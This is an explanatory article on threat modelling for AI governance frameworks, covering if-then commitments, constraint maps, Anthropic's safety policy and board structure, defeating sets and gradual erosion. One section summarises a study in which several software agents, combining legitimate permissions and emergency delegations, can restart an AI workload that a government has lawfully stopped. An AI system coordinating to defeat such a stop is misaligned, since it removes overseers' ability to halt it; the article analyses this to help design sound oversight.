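# Threat modelling for AI governance frameworks

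## What a governance framework is and what threat modelling asks of it

An AI governance framework is the set of rules, bodies and procedures that constrain how people develop or use artificial intelligence. It can be a company's safety policy, a statute, a trust with powers over a company's board, or a treaty. Threat modelling is a practice from computer security in which the people responsible for a system work out, before anything goes wrong, how it could fail and what they will do about it. For a governance framework, this means looking for ways the rules could stop constraining anyone, such as a gap in the wording, an overseer who has come to share the company's interests, years of small amendments, or repeal. Few publications call this work threat modelling, so its methods come mostly from computer security, political science and safety engineering.

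Suppose a governance framework forbids releasing an AI model that has capability X until safeguard Y is in place. X might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and Y a set of protections that keep users from getting that guidance. This rule binds a company only if four conditions hold. There must be a way to measure whether a model has X. Someone must be responsible for using that measurement to decide whether Y is good enough. If they decide it isn't, the release must wait or the company must face a penalty for going ahead. Finally, there must be a set procedure for changing the rule, because a company that can delete it just before a release is hardly constrained.

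Events at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show that whether a threshold has been met depends a good deal on who is judging and what they are judging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's August 2026 risk report with access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Yet the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its newest model, dated the day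 before, said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, seems right that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

The consequences of falling short can also be weak. Anthropic keeps a public roadmap of safety goals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company accepts that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but makes clear that they are not hard commitments. Damage to its reputation would hurt the company, but may not be enough to make it delay a valuable product.

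### If-then commitments

The release rule above is an if-then commitment, the building block of most company safety policies. The developer promises to have mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X (the "tripwire"), and to delay deployment or development if the mitigations need more time. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is the standard introduction.

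Its worked example gives some idea of how much a usable version has to specify. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively so that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to the notes, this person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise, and "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. If a model has this ability, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

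Evaluators can't directly test whether a model has reached that tripwire, since the ideal experiment would have novices build and release a real weapon. Instead, they use laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in or, far more cheaply, sets of questions about chemistry and biology. The questions are easier than the real task, so a poor score is decent evidence that a model is far from the tripwire, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it has reached it. A developer can leave a buffer by adding safeguards once tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

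Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about whether or when dangerous models will arrive can accept the same commitment, since it requires little more than testing until they do and safeguards once they have. The Carnegie primer warns against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and it looks to outside auditors and eventually regulation for enforcement. It also suggests that early commitments include an escape clause, which would let a party set its own commitment aside when a rival that has made no such promise is close to building more capable models. The clause addresses a real worry that careful developers will lose to careless ones, but it also gives someone the power to decide when that condition has been met.

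### Four kinds of framework

A company safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and found few outside assessments of whether companies comply and no standardised audits. The most common example in this field is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December 2026. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company will not promise to follow alone.

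Statutes bind companies whether or not they agree. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incident reporting, and South Korea has a law on "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too soon to say in detail whether such laws change what developers do. There are also proposals for stronger laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation that would include evaluators embedded in companies and limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors.

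A corporate trust or board is part of the company's legal structure, and its members can appoint, overrule or question the managers. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect members of the company's board. Under version 3.4 of the company's policy, the trustees approve the choice of outside reviewers and can request an external review of a risk report, but the board only has to consult them when it changes the policy.

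Treaties bind states, which must then bind the companies in their territory. In late 2026, the United States and China had not yet reached a treaty on the most advanced AI. Amodei welcomes American steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents and asks for wider coordination on safety. Companies have also made voluntary commitments at international meetings, as 16 developers did in Seoul in 2024, but these create no obligations between states.

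These frameworks depend on one another. A law like SB 53 makes a company's safety framework more visible, but a transparency duty does not by itself make the framework's contents stricter. If the company weakens its policy, the public may simply see the weaker policy.

### The four questions

Software teams usually organise threat modelling around four questions: what they are working on, what could go wrong, how they will respond, and whether they did the job well. Adam Shostack, a security consultant who previously worked at Microsoft, refined the questions between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he explains their wording and notes that they can also apply outside technology, for example to corporate decisions. He does not develop a version for institutions, so what follows extends his method.

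To answer "What are we working on?", a software team often draws a diagram of how data move through the program. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead a team to analyse everything at once, including the parts that can no longer be changed. For an institution, the question becomes which constraint we are protecting and in what case it must bind. A group that tries to model the whole EU AI Act will probably never finish, but modelling one duty in it is manageable. The diagram then shows who measures, who judges, who enforces and who can amend. Shostack also observes that every threat model has a perspective, and this matters more with institutions. A company's board may see its own power to amend the policy as a safeguard, while an outside critic sees it as the main weakness.

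Many teams use a checklist to answer "What can go wrong?" STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999, covers six kinds of threat, including tampering with data and gaining unauthorized privileges. Shostack keeps the question loose, partly to avoid quarrels over what counts as a threat. For an institution, the question becomes how a constraint could stop binding. The places to look are the constraint's attack surface, which is all the points where someone can change, evade, influence or remove it (security researchers can measure this numerically for software). In the release rule, these points include the test for X, the official who reads the results, the meaning of "release" and the amendment procedure.

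What can happen at those points goes by several names:

- A direct attack is an open and identifiable act that breaks, overrides or abolishes a constraint. The company releases the model anyway, or a legislature repeals the law.
- Erosion is the loss of a constraint's force through steps that are each permitted or minor, with or without anyone intending the result. The gap between tests grows, "must" turns into "will aim to", and the testing team loses staff; political scientists and safety engineers each have models of such drift.
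- Capture is the steering of an overseer's decisions towards the interests of those it oversees and away from the public's. Anthropic tries to guard against one source of it by excluding outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company.
- A loophole is a gap that lets someone obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. If the rule covers only "release", a company can use the dangerous model internally for a year without breaking it.

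"What are we going to do about it?" has four standard answers in risk management: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. Institutions also need to settle who will do which of these about each route, and with what authority. Drafters could eliminate the internal-use loophole by extending the rule to cover internal use, mitigate it by requiring the company to report such use, or accept it and write down why, a habit Shostack recommends. Transfer is more awkward, because if a company hands a judgement to an outside auditor and the auditor gets it wrong, much of the harm may fall on people who had no part in the arrangement.

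Shostack uses "Did we do a good job?" to mean both whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by a group of practitioners, instead uses "a good enough job" in *What is threat modeling?*, wording he thinks helps beginners but draws attention away from the long term. Software teams can check their work against incident reports and penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in. An institution needs to know whether a constraint would hold in the case that matters, and it has much less evidence to go on. Anthropic, for instance, commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review does not cover substantive outcomes, so a company could pass it every year even if its rule prevented nothing.

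### What changes when the system is an institution

Software executes its rules, so the same input ordinarily gives the same result. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that methods such as STRIDE rest on this assumption and that generative AI already strains it. The assumption never held for institutions, because people interpret the rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out its policy, is explicitly responsible for judgement calls about what the policy means. The company has also stopped defining future safeguards through fixed lists of controls, which it found too rigid, and now asks for a strong argument that risk is low. It concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. This flexibility may well produce better decisions, but it also adds the beliefs and incentives of whoever weighs the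 argument to the attack surface.

A second difference is that an intruder must defeat a defence to gain administrator rights on a computer system, whereas the party with most to gain from removing an institution's rule may lawfully hold the power to amend it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company undertakes to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise its policy, although readers could easily get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy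 v3* that if the company can change the contents at any time, "the central principle is trust". A threat model lists such powers even if nobody is acting in bad faith, because the people who hold them can change, and so can their intentions.

A change to a framework may also be an improvement. An unauthorised change to a software security setting is a fault almost by definition, but amending a rule is often how its authors fix mistakes. The Carnegie primer expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two, and a framework that nobody could amend would preserve those errors. However, corrections and erosion can look alike. Anthropic (2026) recounts in its list of policy versions that the company disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, on the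 ground that rushing makes testing worse. That reason is sensible, but the company also missed its own deadline and then doubled it, and an observer cannot tell from the amendment's wording whether it was mainly a correction or an erosion.

### A working test for failure

A test based on conduct rather than wording would help. A constraint has failed when it no longer changes what anyone does in the case it was written for. By this standard, the three-day delay was a breach but hardly a failure, unless a dangerous model got through in the meantime. The longer interval would be a failure if it let a company release a model that the shorter one would have stopped. A rule can also fail without any change to its wording, if the judge has come to find that each new model falls just below the threshold, whatever the evidence.

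The test is difficult because it requires a comparison with what people would have done without the rule. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic reserves the freedom to pause even where its policy does not require it, so the pause alone cannot show whether the policy or management's own judgement produced it.

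Many good rules change nothing on an ordinary day because nobody wants to do what they forbid, so the test refers to a particular case. For example, a rule against releasing a dangerous model is meant for situations where the model is ready, a competitor is close behind and the safeguard is late. Until that happens, the rule's record provides little evidence of whether it works, and anyone assessing it has to reason from the map of powers and incentives or have people role-play the decision.

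## Mapping who can change each constraint

A threat model starts with a diagram, which for an institution is easiest to draw up as a table of people. This table, called a constraint map, lists each step that has to happen before a rule stops anyone, who carries it out, and who would benefit if it were done badly or not at all.

To build one, an analyst writes the constraint as a single sentence with one party, one action and one condition. "The company will manage biological risks responsibly" is too loose to map. "The company will not release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until safeguards are in place" is specific enough. The analyst then fills in six fields and records, for each of them, who gains if that part of the rule fails. For an imaginary company that polices itself, the map might look like this:

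| Field | Entry | Who gains if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon | The product team, if the definition is so narrow that no model meets it |
| Who measures | The company's testing team | Managers whose launch date depends on a low score |
| Who decides | The chief executive | The chief executive and shareholders, who profit from an early release |
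| Consequence | The release waits | Investors and customers who want the product now |
| Who can amend | The board | Directors who own shares |
| Who supplies money and information | The company, which pays the testers and keeps the test records | Managers who would rather outsiders did not see a poor result |

The analyst should note next to each power the clause that grants it and the clause's date, and write "unknown" where no document settles the matter. Otherwise readers of the table can easily mistake a guess for a fact.

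A name in the right-hand column shows that the person who holds a power also gains from its misuse. It isn't an accusation, but those rows deserve attention first. In this example that is nearly every row, so the rule will hold only as long as the company's leaders want it to. The gain need not be financial. A regulator who finds a violation might accept a doubtful test result to avoid a long and expensive case. Some parties gain when a rule holds. A company benefits if a rival's model is late, and may push for a stricter reading than the rule's drafters intended.

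Money and information have their own row because whoever controls them can weaken a rule without making any formal decision. If a developer gives an outside evaluator one week with a model that needs two months of testing, nobody has changed the rule, but the evaluator will probably find less. (Whether such dependence also bends the evaluator's judgement is a question about capture.)

The amendment row usually leads to another map. If a board can change the rule, the analyst needs to know who chooses the board, and then who can change how the board is chosen. The analyst continues until they reach a power that nobody inside the framework can change, such as a court's authority.

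### Weighing the entry points

A map of a whole policy may have dozens of entries, and they won't all matter equally. Computer scientists have a way to weigh the equivalent points in software. Manadhata and Wing define a system's attack surface as the set of ways an adversary can enter it and potentially cause damage. They consider three kinds of resource: methods (the procedures a program runs), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files). A resource belongs to the attack surface only if an attacker can use it to send data into the system or get data out.

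Each of these resources then contributes to the total according to a ratio:

contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort depends on the access rights someone needs to call it. Suppose an analyst scores administrator rights as 5 and anonymous access as 1. A method that runs with administrator privileges and responds to anonymous users contributes 5 ÷ 1 = 5. If only administrators can call it, it contributes 5 ÷ 5 = 1. The analyst adds up the ratios separately for methods, channels and data items, which gives three totals. Manadhata and Wing measured two file-transfer servers and two email servers this way, and they suggest that developers use the totals to check whether a new version of a program is safer than the old one.

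Much of this is useful for institutions. An analyst can leave out powers that nobody with a motive to misuse them can reach, and rank the rest by how much damage they allow relative to the effort required. A waiver that a chief executive can sign in an afternoon deserves far more attention than a repeal that needs a majority in two legislative chambers, even if both would do equal damage to a rule. It also helps to compare versions of a policy. If a revision lets one officer do what previously took a board vote, that action now takes less effort, even if every safeguard is still in the text.

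The numbers are much harder to carry over. An operating system assigns privileges explicitly, and they are the same for anyone with a given account. Amending a company policy takes almost no effort for a board that agrees with the change and an enormous amount for an outsider, so each power needs a separate estimate for each party. Those estimates will also change after an election, a resignation or a bad financial quarter. Software analysts can check their scores against experience. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems*, which builds on the same ratio, adds data from public catalogues of software vulnerabilities and produces a score between 0 and 1. Nobody keeps a comparable catalogue of how AI governance rules have failed, so analysts don't know enough to justify a score to two decimal places.

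Adding up the ratios also creates a problem. Manadhata and Wing start from the intuition that a larger attack surface makes a system less secure. Suppose a company requires a second, independent official to approve each release. That official is one more person to pressure or deceive, so the total rises, even though anyone who wants an unsafe release now has to win over two people instead of one. The analyst could record the new official as extra effort at the existing entry point, but would already need to know which powers are enough by themselves and which work only together, and this can't be learned from the sum. For institutions, the ratio is probably best used only to rank individual powers roughly.

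### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic's board can change the company's safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the amendment row raises the question of who chooses the board. The trust and Anthropic's seven co-founders divide this power, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, before the company sold shares to the public. The sale closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

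The trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, uses the final prospectus to put the majority at four of seven seats and adds that one of the four needs an additional approval. The trust has five trustee positions, one of them vacant at the time. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and the existing trustees choose new trustees by majority vote.

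The founders hold the only Class F share through their own company. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. The public's Class A shares split the remaining 49.9 percent, regardless of how many exist. Partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no ordinary vote. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the powers of the trust and the founders together as if they were percentages of one vote. The founders can't use their 50.1 percent to fill the trust's seats, and the trust's share carries no vote on general shareholder matters.

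Founder control ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At least five would have to leave. The founders' share keeps its 50.1 percent of the vote even if the company issues new stock or the founders give their other shares away, as each has pledged to do with 80 percent of their equity. But a majority of the remaining founders directs that share, so if only three were left, two people could decide how it votes. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the Class A shareholders decide.

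The pledges complicate the "who gains" column. Founders who have given away most of their stock stand to gain less financially from a weak safety policy, but they would also lose less if they used their votes badly.

The trust's majority depends on the trustees filling their seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's map of the company published earlier in October, records that a director had resigned in May and that the trust had not yet appointed a replacement. This left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive, one of the latter three, generally had the power to break ties. The trust had therefore lost its working majority for months without anyone changing a rule. The additional approval required for one seat could have the same effect, since a disagreement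 over a candidate might leave the seat empty.

Even with a full board, the trustees have only indirect influence. Popular AI notes that the filing denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. If the trustees thought a planned release was dangerous, they could advise against it and eventually replace directors, but they couldn't stop it themselves.

A supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's share has no expiry date, but that doesn't protect the trust from amendment. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that the required supermajority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the same lawyers calling this power to amend "a kind of failsafe"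 against the trustees, and quotes Anthropic's statement that such changes do not need the trustees' consent. Neither quotation gives the size of the supermajority. The charter that loops examined contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust, and loops inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

The public offering may have changed these terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described those votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. A careful map would mark Mowshowitz's reading as provisional until someone checks it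 against the clause itself, including the percentage required and which share classes vote.

If he is right, the amendment row looks worrying. The founders could elect the whole board if the trust's seats passed to the general shareholder vote, so half of the group that can make that change would have a great deal of control to gain from it. There is still a decent argument for an override. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company, but this independence doesn't guarantee good judgement. The trustees pick their own successors and can serve indefinitely, so without an override it would be very difficult for anyone to correct a trust that had gone wrong. Whether the override is a safeguard or a weakness depends largely on how hard it is to use.

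The constraints in the money row can be changed mostly by investors and suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to exhibits to the filing, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner describes other contracts that set when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. These rights give no one a vote on safety policy, but a long pause that cut revenue could make money harder to obtain while the board was deciding whether to continue the pause. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

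### Why changes need reviewing together

Suppose Mowshowitz is right and neither the founders nor the employees can overrule the trust alone. A reviewer who examined the two classes of share separately would find nothing wrong with either, and would miss that their holders can overrule the trust together.

In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) work through a problem of this kind exactly for a small invented system. Five software agents run computing infrastructure, handling jobs such as scheduling and cyber defence. A government has lawfully stopped a high-risk AI workload. The agents keep using permissions that each have a legitimate purpose, and four emergency delegations, each approved by a different office, expand what they may do. The stop fails if the workload can restart.

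Their audit writes each permission as a condition and an effect: if certain facts hold, the agent may do something that makes another fact true. Starting from a defined state, the auditor follows every sequence of permitted actions and checks whether any of them ends with the workload running. The auditor repeats this for every group of agents, and for every combination of delegations. Sahoo and Shenk compare this with more limited reviews:

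| Review | What the auditor checks | What it finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agents | Each agent alone, from the normal starting state | No failure |
| Single agents, varied starts | Each agent alone, from six possible starting states | One agent can defeat the stop from some of them |
| Coalitions | Every group of agents, from the normal starting state | 10 of 31 groups can defeat the stop |
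| Delegations | Every combination of the four delegations, with all agents acting | 7 of 16 combinations allow the stop to fail |

Five agents can form 31 groups, including single agents. The ten dangerous groups are two core groups, one of two agents and one of three, and every larger group that contains either, because adding agents to a group that can already defeat the stop doesn't make it safe. Four delegations give 16 combinations, counting the case of no delegations. No single delegation is dangerous, but two of the six pairs are, as are all four sets of three and the full set. Different offices approve the two delegations in each dangerous pair, so each office could review its own delegation carefully and still miss the problem.

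Sahoo and Shenk derived all of this by hand, without code or experiments. Their agents follow fixed permissions and do not learn or plan. The fraction 10 out of 31 depends on how they divided the permissions among the agents, so it is not a probability of failure. The paper is good evidence that reviewing powers one at a time can miss a serious failure. Sahoo and Shenk do not claim to show how often real systems contain such combinations, and the paper provides no evidence about it.

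In the model, a fact left over from an earlier episode can reduce the further authority that a failure needs, but never increase it. Institutions have leftovers too, such as an emergency exemption that nobody cancelled. A reviewer should therefore start from the powers that people hold today, including temporary ones still in force, and not from the framework as first drafted.

The independence of a group's members also matters. Sahoo and Shenk count both the agents in a coalition and the agents' separate origins, and the two members of their coalition share a single origin. Anthropic's founders and employees are formally two groups, but they may not be independent either. Some of the founders run the company, and its employees may be reluctant to vote against them. Requiring both groups' votes would then protect less than it appears to.

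### Defeating sets and blocking sets

The same reasoning works with pencil and paper for a short policy. Imagine a rule under which an outside evaluator tests each new model, and the developer may not release one that scores above a danger threshold. The evaluator's report goes to a regulator, who can order a retest if the work looks inadequate. The developer has four powers:

- A: set the threshold
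- B: choose the evaluator
- C: redact the report
- D: grant a waiver

With A alone, the developer can set the threshold so high that no model reaches it, and with D alone, it can exempt any model it likes. B and C are enough together, because the developer can choose an evaluator who will pass the model and then hide the evidence that the tests were poor. B is not enough alone, because the regulator would see from a lenient evaluator's report how thin the testing was and order a retest. C is not enough alone either, because an independent evaluator would still fail a dangerous model, whatever the developer blacked out afterwards.

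A defeating set is a combination of powers that is enough to stop the rule from binding. It is minimal if removing any one power would leave the rule intact. Here the minimal defeating sets are {A}, {D} and {B, C}. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four powers, 13 defeat the rule. The exceptions are no powers at all, B alone, and C alone.

To protect the rule, its drafters have to remove a blocking set, which is a set of powers that includes at least one from every minimal defeating set. (Mathematicians call it a hitting set, and Sahoo and Shenk credit its use for this purpose to a 1987 paper by Reiter.) In the example, A and D must both be removed, since either can defeat the rule alone. B or C must also be removed, since together they can defeat it. The drafters must therefore remove at least three of the four powers, and the smallest blocking sets are {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}.

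The number depends on how much the minimal sets overlap. In Sahoo and Shenk's model, both core groups include the same agent, so removing that agent's powers blocks every failure they found. But it could also interfere with the agent's legitimate work. The drafters of the imaginary policy face a similar choice between B and C. They might have the regulator choose the evaluator and let the developer keep C, since redaction can keep dangerous details out of circulation. Or they could leave the choice of evaluator unchanged and require the developer to give the regulator the full report in confidence.

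Drafters can also split a power between parties instead of removing it. If a waiver needs the regulator's signature as well as the developer's, {D} is no longer a defeating set, because the developer and regulator would have to act together. This helps only if the regulator is willing to refuse.

The sets are particularly useful when someone proposes a change. Suppose the policy at first gave the developer only B, and the developer now asks for C to protect its trade secrets. C is harmless if somebody else picks the evaluator, but this developer already has B, so granting C would complete the defeating set {B, C}. A reviewer who considers redaction alone will miss this. The reviewer has to add the proposed power to those already in force and look for defeating sets again. If the developer can also rewrite the document that assigns these powers, that power is a fourth minimal defeating set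 by itself, and the drafters would have to remove four powers instead of three.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten powers have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million. For large systems, Sahoo and Shenk suggest a shortcut from software debugging. In its simplest form, the analyst starts with a combination known to defeat the rule and removes one power at a time, putting it back if the remaining powers can't defeat the rule without it. When no more powers can be removed, the remaining powers are a minimal defeating set. There may be other minimal sets, including smaller ones, so the analyst should repeat the search from different starting combinations before deciding which powers to remove.

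## How gradual erosion differs from direct attack

If the developer in the imaginary release policy signed a waiver, outsiders would probably notice, since a waiver has a date and a signature. Defeating the rule through the choice of evaluator and the redactions could take years. The developer might move to a cheaper evaluator, redact a little more each time, and have a sensible reason at every step. The waiver is a direct attack on the rule and the slow route is erosion. They tend to differ as follows:

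| | Direct attack | Erosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | People can point to the act | Each step looks routine |
| Legality | Sometimes illegal (a coup), sometimes lawful (a repeal) | Usually lawful, or a small breach that nobody punishes |
| Number of actors | Often a few people acting together | Often many, who may not know of one another |
| Intent | Someone wants the constraint gone | Someone may plan it, or nobody may |
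| Speed | Hours to months | Usually years |
| Reversibility | Can be quick, if opponents keep the power to undo it | Usually slow, because staff, budgets and habits have adjusted |
| Evidence | The order, the vote or the breach | A comparison of rules, staffing and decisions over time |

In practice, the most important difference between gradual erosion and direct attack is the evidence needed to detect them. People guarding against a direct attack can watch for an event, but they can detect erosion only if they have a record of how the rule worked earlier. Legality is a poor way to distinguish the two, because a direct attack can be lawful and open, as when a legislature repeals a safety law. Reversibility is also an uncertain test, because a successful coup may remove everyone who could undo it.

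Gradual erosion can make a direct attack easier. An agency that has lost most of its inspectors is easier to abolish, since fewer people will miss it. An opponent who finds a rule hard to repeal may erode it instead, so making repeal harder doesn't necessarily make the rule safer.

### Four modes of slow change

Political scientists have studied this kind of change in welfare states, labour markets and constitutions. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) that small steps can transform an institution without a crisis or a clean break. James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), work with four modes, each of which has a plausible counterpart in AI governance:

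- Displacement means removing a rule and putting another in its place. Anthropic did this when it replaced fixed lists of safeguards with a requirement for a strong argument that risk is low, and also when it dropped its commitment to pause.
- Layering means adding a new rule beside an old one in a way that changes how the old one works. Anthropic added the founders' share beside its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which matters a good deal if Mowshowitz is right about the override.
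- Drift means that a rule stays the same while the world changes around it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, the presumption will miss more of the models it was meant for, unless the European Commission uses its power to adjust the figure.
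- Conversion means turning an existing rule to a different purpose. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, imagines an executive who inherits a language-model system for checking that an agency's decisions are lawful, and uses it to find defensible ways of going after political opponents.

None of these modes is harmful in itself, and layering can even strengthen a framework.

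Jacob Hacker's work on the American welfare state explains why drift is easy to miss. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), he argued that most social programmes had survived attempts to cut them but protected people less and less, because jobs and families had changed and the programmes hadn't. Opponents could weaken a programme by blocking updates, without winning a vote to repeal it. Similarly, a developer that quietly prevents a legislature from updating a threshold may gain as much as it would from the threshold's repeal. A constraint map should therefore record who can block an amendment as well as who can make one.

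Mahoney and Thelen also suggest that when to expect each mode depends on whether a rule's defenders can veto formal changes and how much discretion people have in applying it. If the veto is strong, they expect layering where discretion is low and drift where it is high. If the veto is weak, they expect displacement where discretion is low and conversion where it is high. On this reasoning, a statute is more likely to fall out of date or acquire exceptions than to disappear. A company policy that a board can rewrite and that leaves much to an officer's judgement should be prone to conversion. Anthropic has openly rewritten its policy anyway, so the scheme is probably better for deciding where to look first than for ruling anything out.

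### Lawful backsliding

Slow change can also be a deliberate strategy. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo found that classic coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common since the Cold War. A more typical threat had become what she calls executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power one at a time. These leaders usually work through parliaments, courts or referendums, so opponents can't point to a single moment when democracy ended.

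Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of law and politics, describes the same method in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), where leaders use an election victory as a mandate to rewrite the laws that constrain them. In Hungary, a standard example, the government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. A retirement age of 62 is unremarkable, but the change forced out many senior judges at once. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. Scheppele had earlier used "Frankenstate" for a constitution that leaders assemble from parts that each work well in some respectable democracy. A reviewer who checks those parts individually will miss the danger, just as a reviewer of single permissions missed it in Sahoo and Shenk's example.

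Ozan Varol's *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015) describes how leaders use ordinary laws, such as libel and tax laws, against their opponents. This is particularly hard to challenge because every democracy has such laws and any one prosecution may be justified, so a critic has to show a pattern. A critic would have to do the same if a regulator audited only the AI companies that had criticised the government.

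This research applies only partly to AI companies. It assumes a leader who wants to escape constraints and a constitution meant to keep that leader removable. A company's board has no duty to preserve an opposition, and its members may believe that every change improves safety.

### Erosion without an attacker

A constraint can fail even when nobody wants it to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and identified a pattern she called the normalization of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they come to see the departure as normal.

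*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells the Challenger case and applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Engineers had documented erosion of the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and they had to show that the launch was unsafe. The managers who overruled them sincerely believed the launch would be safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died. A threat model limited to people with bad motives would have missed this danger.

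In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why such drift tends to go in one direction. He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first it goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff have more work than they can handle, and beyond the third it has an accident. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff look for easier ways to work. Both pressures move the organisation towards the accident boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that is. Where there are several layers of defence, one team's shortcut may have no visible effect, and its danger depends on which shortcuts other teams have taken.

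Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in past disasters and argue that all four are at work in AI development. One is structural secrecy, in which an organisation's divisions and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it, without anyone deciding to hide it.

| Mechanism | In a past disaster | Proposed counterpart in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times | Companies and countries compete, so testing looks like delay |
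| False assurance from past success | Shuttles kept returning with damaged seals | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled small faults informally, and those with the authority to act never heard of them | Warnings from safety staff may not reach the people who decide on releases |
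| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

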